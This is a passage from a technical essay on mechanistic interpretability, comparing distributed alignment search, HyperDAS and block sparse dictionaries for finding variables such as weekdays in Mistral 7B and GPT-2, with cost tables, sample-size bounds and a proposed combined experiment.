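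The experiment would not be difficult. Mistral 7B is a natural choice, since Dalili and Mahdavi have trained a dictionary on it with blocks of eight directions, and it answers most weekday questions correctly. A fair version for the starting day could run as follows:

1. **Same place.** Use the layer on which the dictionary was trained and the token of the day itself, and train DAS there too.
2. **One block.** Choose the block on training prompts only, before running any swaps on the test set. For months, Dalili and Mahdavi selected units active on at least 20% of the occurrences of some month name and on fewer than 1% of background tokens. This rule admits a unit that responds only to March, so a single-unit test should require activity for every day.
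3. **Same dimension.** Compare both methods at two, four and eight dimensions. For the smaller sizes, keep the directions along which the block's contribution varies most between days.
4. **Same swap.** Turn each candidate into a projection and swap with it in the same way, so that neither an offset nor reconstruction error affects the comparison.
5. **Same scores.** Report IIA over all 42 ordered pairs of different days. Separately, report how often the offset in the question, a month mentioned nearby and the language of the answer stay the same.

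The comparison should also include multi-task DAS, since it isolated latitude far better than plain DAS in RAVEL. The most informative figure would be each method's IIA at the same level of isolation.

Withholding values does not test generalisation equally for the two methods. If DAS trains on pairs drawn from five days, 20 of the 42 pairs are available for training and the other 22 involve a day it has never swapped. The dictionary's training text will already have included all seven days, even if only five were used to choose the block. This is an advantage of training without labels. Running DAS again with all seven days would show how much of any difference comes from the missing labels.

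It would help to include simpler candidates at the same dimensions: the top principal components of the seven daily averages, an equal number of SAE directions, and a random subspace whose change is scaled to the same length. If PCA matched DAS and the block, the days of the week would be too easy a test to distinguish the methods.

The same design works for an ordinal variable such as age if the score is the average error in years instead of the share of exact matches. Exact matching is too strict because, when a swap should produce 35, it counts 34 as a failure just like 70, even though 34 is nearly right. The average error can also be computed separately for ages inside and outside the training range.

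## What each method costs in labels, data and computation

DAS needs a correct answer for every swap it trains on, and it must be trained again for each new variable. A dictionary needs hundreds of millions of tokens but no labels, and one training run covers every variable it can find at the layer it is trained on. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a single network to choose token positions and subspaces for many labelled variables.

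The first table shows what each method needs before training starts.

| Method | Labels for training | Causal model needed first? | Data in one published run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | Correct answer after each swap | Yes | 3,584 pairs (weekdays) |
| Boundless DAS | Correct answer after each swap | Yes | 20,000 pairs (prices) |
| HyperDAS | Correct answer after each swap, plus a description of the variable | Yes, a simple one | 12,063 pairs (latitude) |
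| Curve through averages | Value of the variable in each prompt | No | 49 questions (weekdays) |
| Standard SAE | None | No | 300 million tokens (GPT-2) |
| Block dictionary | None | No | 300 million tokens (GPT-2) |

The second shows the training and the work left afterwards. The DAS figures are for a 4,096-dimensional activation, and the dictionary figures are for GPT-2.

| Method | Trained numbers | Repeat for each | Work left for a person |
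|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, $k=2$ | 8,192 | Variable, layer, token position | Compare values of $k$, check the order of the codes, run controls |
| Boundless DAS | 16.8 million | Causal model, layer, token position | Check the order of the codes, run controls |
| HyperDAS | An eight-block transformer and a shared subspace | Layer | Check the tokens and subspaces it picks |
| Curve through averages | None by gradient descent | Variable, layer, token position | Test withheld values and the effect on outputs |
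| Standard SAE | 38 million | Layer | Find the variable's latents, group them, test the group |
| Block dictionary | 38 million | Layer | Find the variable's block, plot its codes, test it |

### Labels for swaps

Labels take almost no work to produce when a rule generates them. For example, each of the 49 weekday questions can be paired with 36 others that differ in both day and offset, which makes 1,764 pairs, and every answer follows from calendar arithmetic.

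Datasets of facts take more work to build, because someone has to look up the answers and the model has to be able to answer correctly. For RAVEL, Huang and colleagues collected 6,828 cities, people and other entities, then kept the 2,800 on which Llama 2 7B was most accurate. They also checked open-ended answers, such as the duties of an occupation, by hand.

DAS also needs a task that the model can do. In 2023, Wu and colleagues tried mathematics, logic, question answering and code on several open models with 7 to 30 billion parameters before settling on the price task for Boundless DAS. They mostly struggled to find anything the models did well. This requirement is much less of a constraint with current models.

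### Trained parameters

A two-dimensional DAS subspace of a 4,096-dimensional activation has $2 \times 4096 = 8192$ trained parameters. A full rotation has $4096^2$, or about 16.8 million, which is 2,048 times as many. The gap widens in larger models because the subspace's parameter count grows in proportion to the activation's width, while the full rotation's grows with the square of the width. For BLOOM-176B, whose activations have 14,336 dimensions, Wu and colleagues calculate that a full rotation has 205 million parameters, while two directions would need 28,672. Rotating the activations of ten Alpaca tokens together would take about 1.7 billion parameters, too many for the GPUs they had.

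The GPT-2 dictionary that Dalili and Mahdavi trained has 24,576 decoder columns of length 768 and an encoder of the same size:

$$2 \times 24{,}576 \times 768 \approx 37.7 \text{ million}.$$

The dictionary's 37.7 million weights come to 9,216 for each of its 4,096 blocks, only twice what DAS would train for one six-dimensional subspace in GPT-2. The dictionary is large because it has thousands of blocks, most of which will have nothing to do with the weekday. The Grassmannian design would need half as many weights.

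### Running the model during training

The language model stays frozen while DAS trains, so one can compute the activations up to the chosen layer once and store them. Each training step still has to run the later layers forward from the altered activation, then backward to find how the output depends on the subspace. A backward pass through frozen weights takes about as much computation as a forward pass, so each training step with an intervention halfway up the model takes roughly the computation of one full forward pass on the prompt.

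A dictionary's loss depends only on the activation and its reconstruction, so it can be trained on stored activations without running the model's later layers. Huang and colleagues timed sparse autoencoder and DAS training for Llama 2 7B on a single RTX A6000 GPU. A standard sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents took about 100 seconds to train on 100,000 stored activations, or 1 millisecond each. DAS with 128 dimensions took about 50 seconds for 1,000 interventions, or 50 milliseconds each.

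The dictionary needs far more examples, however. At these speeds, one pass over the 3,584 weekday pairs would take three minutes, while 300 million activations would take 83 hours, not counting the time to produce them. (The GPT-2 dictionary has fewer than a third as many weights as that autoencoder, so it would train faster.)

A single DAS run takes little compute, but finding the right layer and token position can take many runs. Each Boundless DAS run on Alpaca took about 1.5 hours on one A100. Wu and colleagues repeated it for seven layers, a range of token positions, four causal models and three random seeds, and also ran several robustness tests. In total, the experiments took about two weeks on 16 GPUs. That is about 5,400 GPU-hours, enough for roughly 3,600 runs.

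Controls require additional runs. In one control, the method reached an IIA of up to 69% on a randomly initialised LLaMA-7B, close to the 66% from always giving the most common answer. The score fell to 0% on robustness tests, which showed that the alignment had arisen by chance.

### Producing the activations

Most of the computation for training a dictionary on a large model goes into producing the training data. Dalili and Mahdavi found that running Mistral 7B on a million tokens and saving the layer-8 activations took about 25 times as long as the dictionary's forward and backward passes on those activations.

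They ran the full model, although the activations entering layer 8 depend only on the first eight of its 32 layers. Stopping there would cut the ratio to about 6. The ratio also depends on the relative sizes of the model and the dictionary. For each token, a forward pass takes roughly two operations per model weight, and dictionary training takes roughly six per dictionary weight. For GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights, this gives about 0.25 billion operations per token for computing the activations and 0.23 billion for training the dictionary. The estimate is rough, since it gives a ratio of only 9 for Mistral compared with the measured 25, but it suggests that the ratio is lower for small models.

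Because activations take so much computation to produce, it makes sense to reuse them. If producing them takes 25 units of computation and training a dictionary takes 1, ten dictionaries take 35 units with shared activations and 260 without. This saving matters because choosing the block size and the number of active blocks takes many runs. *Structuring Sparsity* trained 96 configurations of each of its three designs. However, reused activations have to be stored. At two bytes per number, 500 million Mistral activations from one layer take up 4.1 terabytes, compared with 0.46 terabytes for 300 million from GPT-2.

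We can also estimate how many variables a dictionary must recover before it takes less computation than running multi-task DAS on each one. Running Mistral 7B on the 500 million tokens used for its block dictionary takes about $7.2 \times 10^{18}$ operations. Sun and colleagues report $1.9 \times 10^{17}$ operations per epoch for multi-task DAS on one attribute, the country of a city, in the slightly larger Llama 3 8B. They train for five epochs, so computing the dictionary's activations takes as many operations as running DAS on seven or eight such attributes at a single layer and token position.

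Weekday arithmetic has far fewer pairs, so with the same computation per pair, the break-even point would be about 34 variables. Trying several token positions lowers that number, because a dictionary covers every position in its layer. The dictionary might not contain the variable as one block, though, and then the comparison doesn't help.

### How many examples a subspace needs

Dalili and Mahdavi also argue that splitting a variable increases the number of activations needed to learn it. They compare two bounds. One is for estimating the whole subspace of a feature that spans $q$ of the activation's $d$ dimensions. It assumes that

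- every sample contains this feature and nothing else, with no noise;
- the samples are independent and spread evenly over the full sphere of radius $t$ in the feature's subspace;
- $q$ is known, and the estimate is the span of the top $q$ eigenvectors of the average of $hh^\top$.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every point of the feature then lies within $\varepsilon$ of the estimated subspace if the number of samples satisfies

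$$n \ge 128\,q^2 \log\!\left(\frac{2d}{\delta}\right)\frac{t^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

This is polynomial in both the dimension and the required precision.

The other bound is for a dictionary that has already split the feature into $N$ fixed directions. Only one direction is active at a time, and each sample goes to the direction whose line is nearest. For every direction to receive at least one sample with probability $1-\delta$, the number of samples must satisfy

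$$n \ge (N-1)\log\!\left(\frac{N(1-\delta)}{\delta}\right).$$

The logarithm appears because later samples mostly repeat earlier ones, as when someone collecting a set of cards is missing only the last few. When few directions can be active at once, $N$ can grow exponentially with the feature's dimension, and the number of samples grows with it.

For a circle, the split dictionary seems to need far fewer samples under these formulas. With 4,096 dimensions, an error of 10% and 95% confidence, the subspace formula gives about 615,000 samples. The split dictionary covers the circle to the same precision with sixteen lines, for which the second formula requires only 86 samples.

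But these numbers are not directly comparable, because the first is a number of samples that is always enough and the second is a minimum. The first is also extremely loose. Without noise, any two samples that are not on the same line through the origin span the plane, so the eigenvectors recover it exactly. In general, $q$ samples are enough with probability one. In this idealised setting, the advantage of a subspace is therefore larger than the theorem suggests. Its advantage is unknown in realistic settings, where noise and other features are present.

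The second formula also understates the data needed, since one sample is far too few to learn a direction. Even the 77 month latents in the standard Mistral dictionary would need only about 554 month names for each to receive one, if the names were spread evenly among them. Training on hundreds of millions of tokens provides many more than that. Sample size is more likely to matter for rare variables. A variable that appears on one token in 100,000 has only 3,000 examples in 300 million tokens, whether it ends up in one block or in many latents.

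### Labels after unlabelled training

Training a block dictionary on GPT-2 produces 4,096 unnamed blocks, and finding the one for weekdays requires labels. To choose blocks for their steering experiments, Dalili and Mahdavi ranked them by how well the length of the code separated month or weekday names from other tokens. Their word-family tests also used labels to choose the blocks and train the classifiers.

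Finding blocks for image variables also took labels. *Structuring Sparsity* used the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of classified photographs, to pick the best block for each class, and used known sun positions to search for lighting blocks. Testing whether a block affects the model's answers also requires the same counterfactual answers as DAS.

Still, after unlabelled training, labels are needed only to choose one of 4,096 blocks, which takes 12 bits of information. DAS uses labels to fit a plane in 4,096 dimensions, which has 8,188 free parameters, not counting rotations within the plane. A few labelled sentences for each day may therefore be enough to find a block, with less risk of overfitting. The chosen block still needs testing on other sentences, because the best of thousands of candidates will look somewhat better than it is.

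If researchers aren't looking for a particular variable, they have to inspect blocks instead of labelling data. Inspecting all 4,096 blocks at two minutes each would take about 137 hours. Automatic descriptions can narrow the search, but a description of when a block is active doesn't show whether its codes form a circle. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that interpreting the coordinates inside a block often relies on manual inspection.

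### Automating the search with HyperDAS

HyperDAS replaces the manual search over token positions with a hypernetwork, a network whose output sets the parameters of another computation. For a chosen layer, it works as follows:

1. The hypernetwork takes a description such as "the country of a city", together with the language model's activations on the base and source prompts, and produces a single vector.
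2. It uses this vector to score every pairing of a base token with a source token, and the highest-scoring pairs become the places to swap.
3. It turns the vector into another vector $v$, which reflects a shared 128-dimensional subspace into a new position.
4. It swaps the reflected subspace between the chosen tokens, and training adjusts the hypernetwork and the shared subspace to produce the correct answers.

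If the rows of $R'$ span the shared subspace, the reflected one is

$$R = R'\left(I - \frac{2vv^\top}{v^\top v}\right).$$

Sun and colleagues trained a separate hypernetwork for each of RAVEL's five entity types and got an average score of 84.7 with Llama 3 8B, compared with 76.0 for multi-task DAS. A single hypernetwork for all five types scored 80.7.

HyperDAS takes about 2.4 times as much computation per epoch as multi-task DAS at one fixed position, so it could use less overall if multi-task DAS would have to be tried at three or more positions. HyperDAS also needs 52 GB of memory on top of the language model, compared with 4.1 GB per attribute for multi-task DAS. It therefore uses less memory only if multi-task DAS holds 13 or more attributes in memory at once, and training the attributes one after another avoids that.

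The method still needs labels. For latitude alone, the training set has 3,813 pairs in which the answer should change and 8,250 in which it should stay the same. Researchers also still have to choose the layer, and Sun and colleagues compared layers by running the method on every second one.

The extra flexibility gives the hypernetwork new ways to score well without isolating an attribute. In one version, it could detect which attribute the base prompt asked about, and it learned to get perfect isolation scores by making no swap whenever that attribute differed from the one in the description. Sun and colleagues fixed this by hiding the part of the prompt that names the attribute. In late layers, the method also chose odd places to intervene, such as punctuation in structured text.

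The vector $v$ depends on the two prompts as well as the description, so the subspace can change from one pair of prompts to the next. This is a more basic problem for recovering a variable as one unit. Sun and colleagues found that the vectors for each attribute cluster together, and suggest that different attributes have different subspaces. But a reflection leaves every direction perpendicular to $v$ unchanged, so by the formula above, any two of these 128-dimensional subspaces share at least 126 dimensions. Only the remaining directions, at most two in each subspace, and the choice of tokens can separate latitude from country. HyperDAS is more useful for finding where to intervene than for measuring the shape of a variable, and one could then run ordinary DAS at the positions it finds.

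### Choosing a method

If the variable is known and its counterfactual answers are available, as in weekday arithmetic, it makes sense to start with the method that needs the least computation. This method averages the activations for each day, uses PCA to find a plane, and swaps the activations' components in that plane between prompts. At the speed Huang and colleagues report, 20 seconds per 1,000 interventions, testing all 1,764 pairs takes about 35 seconds. If the plane passes, training may be unnecessary. Otherwise, the next step is to run DAS at a few values of $k$, using the multi-task version if other variables need to stay fixed. HyperDAS is worth considering when there are many variables and nobody knows which tokens hold them.

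A known, ordered variable may have labels but no counterfactual answers. For example, blog posts may be labelled with the writer's age, but we can't say exactly how a post should continue if the writer were ten years older, so DAS has nothing to train on. We can instead fit a curve through the average activations for most of the ages and check that the remaining ages fall near it in the right order. Moving activations along the curve can then show whether the text becomes more typical of older or younger writers. Without that test, the curve shows only that the model represents age, not that it uses the representation.

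To find an unknown variable, researchers can train a block dictionary, or use a public one if it exists for the model and layer. They can then run PCA on each block's contributions and look for loops and curves, starting with the blocks that score as most irreducible. Training a second dictionary with another random seed is worthwhile, since a variable that splits in one run may be intact in another. Once they can name the variable, they can collect labels for it and test it like any other.

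These approaches can also be combined, with a dictionary proposing a block and interventions testing and refining it. This is a proposal, since no published study appears to have tried the whole procedure with a block dictionary. For weekdays in Mistral 7B, it could run as follows:

1. Use labelled sentences for all seven days to find the block whose code best predicts the day.
2. Swap the block's subspace between prompts, and measure both IIA and how often other variables keep their values.
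3. Train DAS inside the block. If the columns of $B$ are perpendicular unit directions spanning the block, search only over $V = BU$. With eight directions in the block and $k=2$, the matrix $U$ has 16 entries, compared with 8,192 for an unrestricted $V$.
4. Train DAS on the whole activation with the same $k$, starting from the result of step 3, and compare the two on new prompts.

If the restricted search does as well as the unrestricted one, the block contains everything needed for those swaps. If it does much worse, the block may be missing part of the variable, and one can repeat step 3 with the span of two or three blocks. The unrestricted search may also have done better by overfitting or by using a dormant pathway. The restricted search should be less prone to both because it has far fewer parameters to fit, and a block is unlikely to include a direction along which activations never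 vary, since any output there adds to the reconstruction error.

Engels and colleagues came closest to this proposal when they took a weekday plane from a cluster of ordinary latents and tested it with interventions, but they did not use the results to refine the plane. The MIB benchmark used swaps to choose among single latents, without adjusting their directions. With a dictionary already trained, testing the proposal would probably take only minutes or hours.
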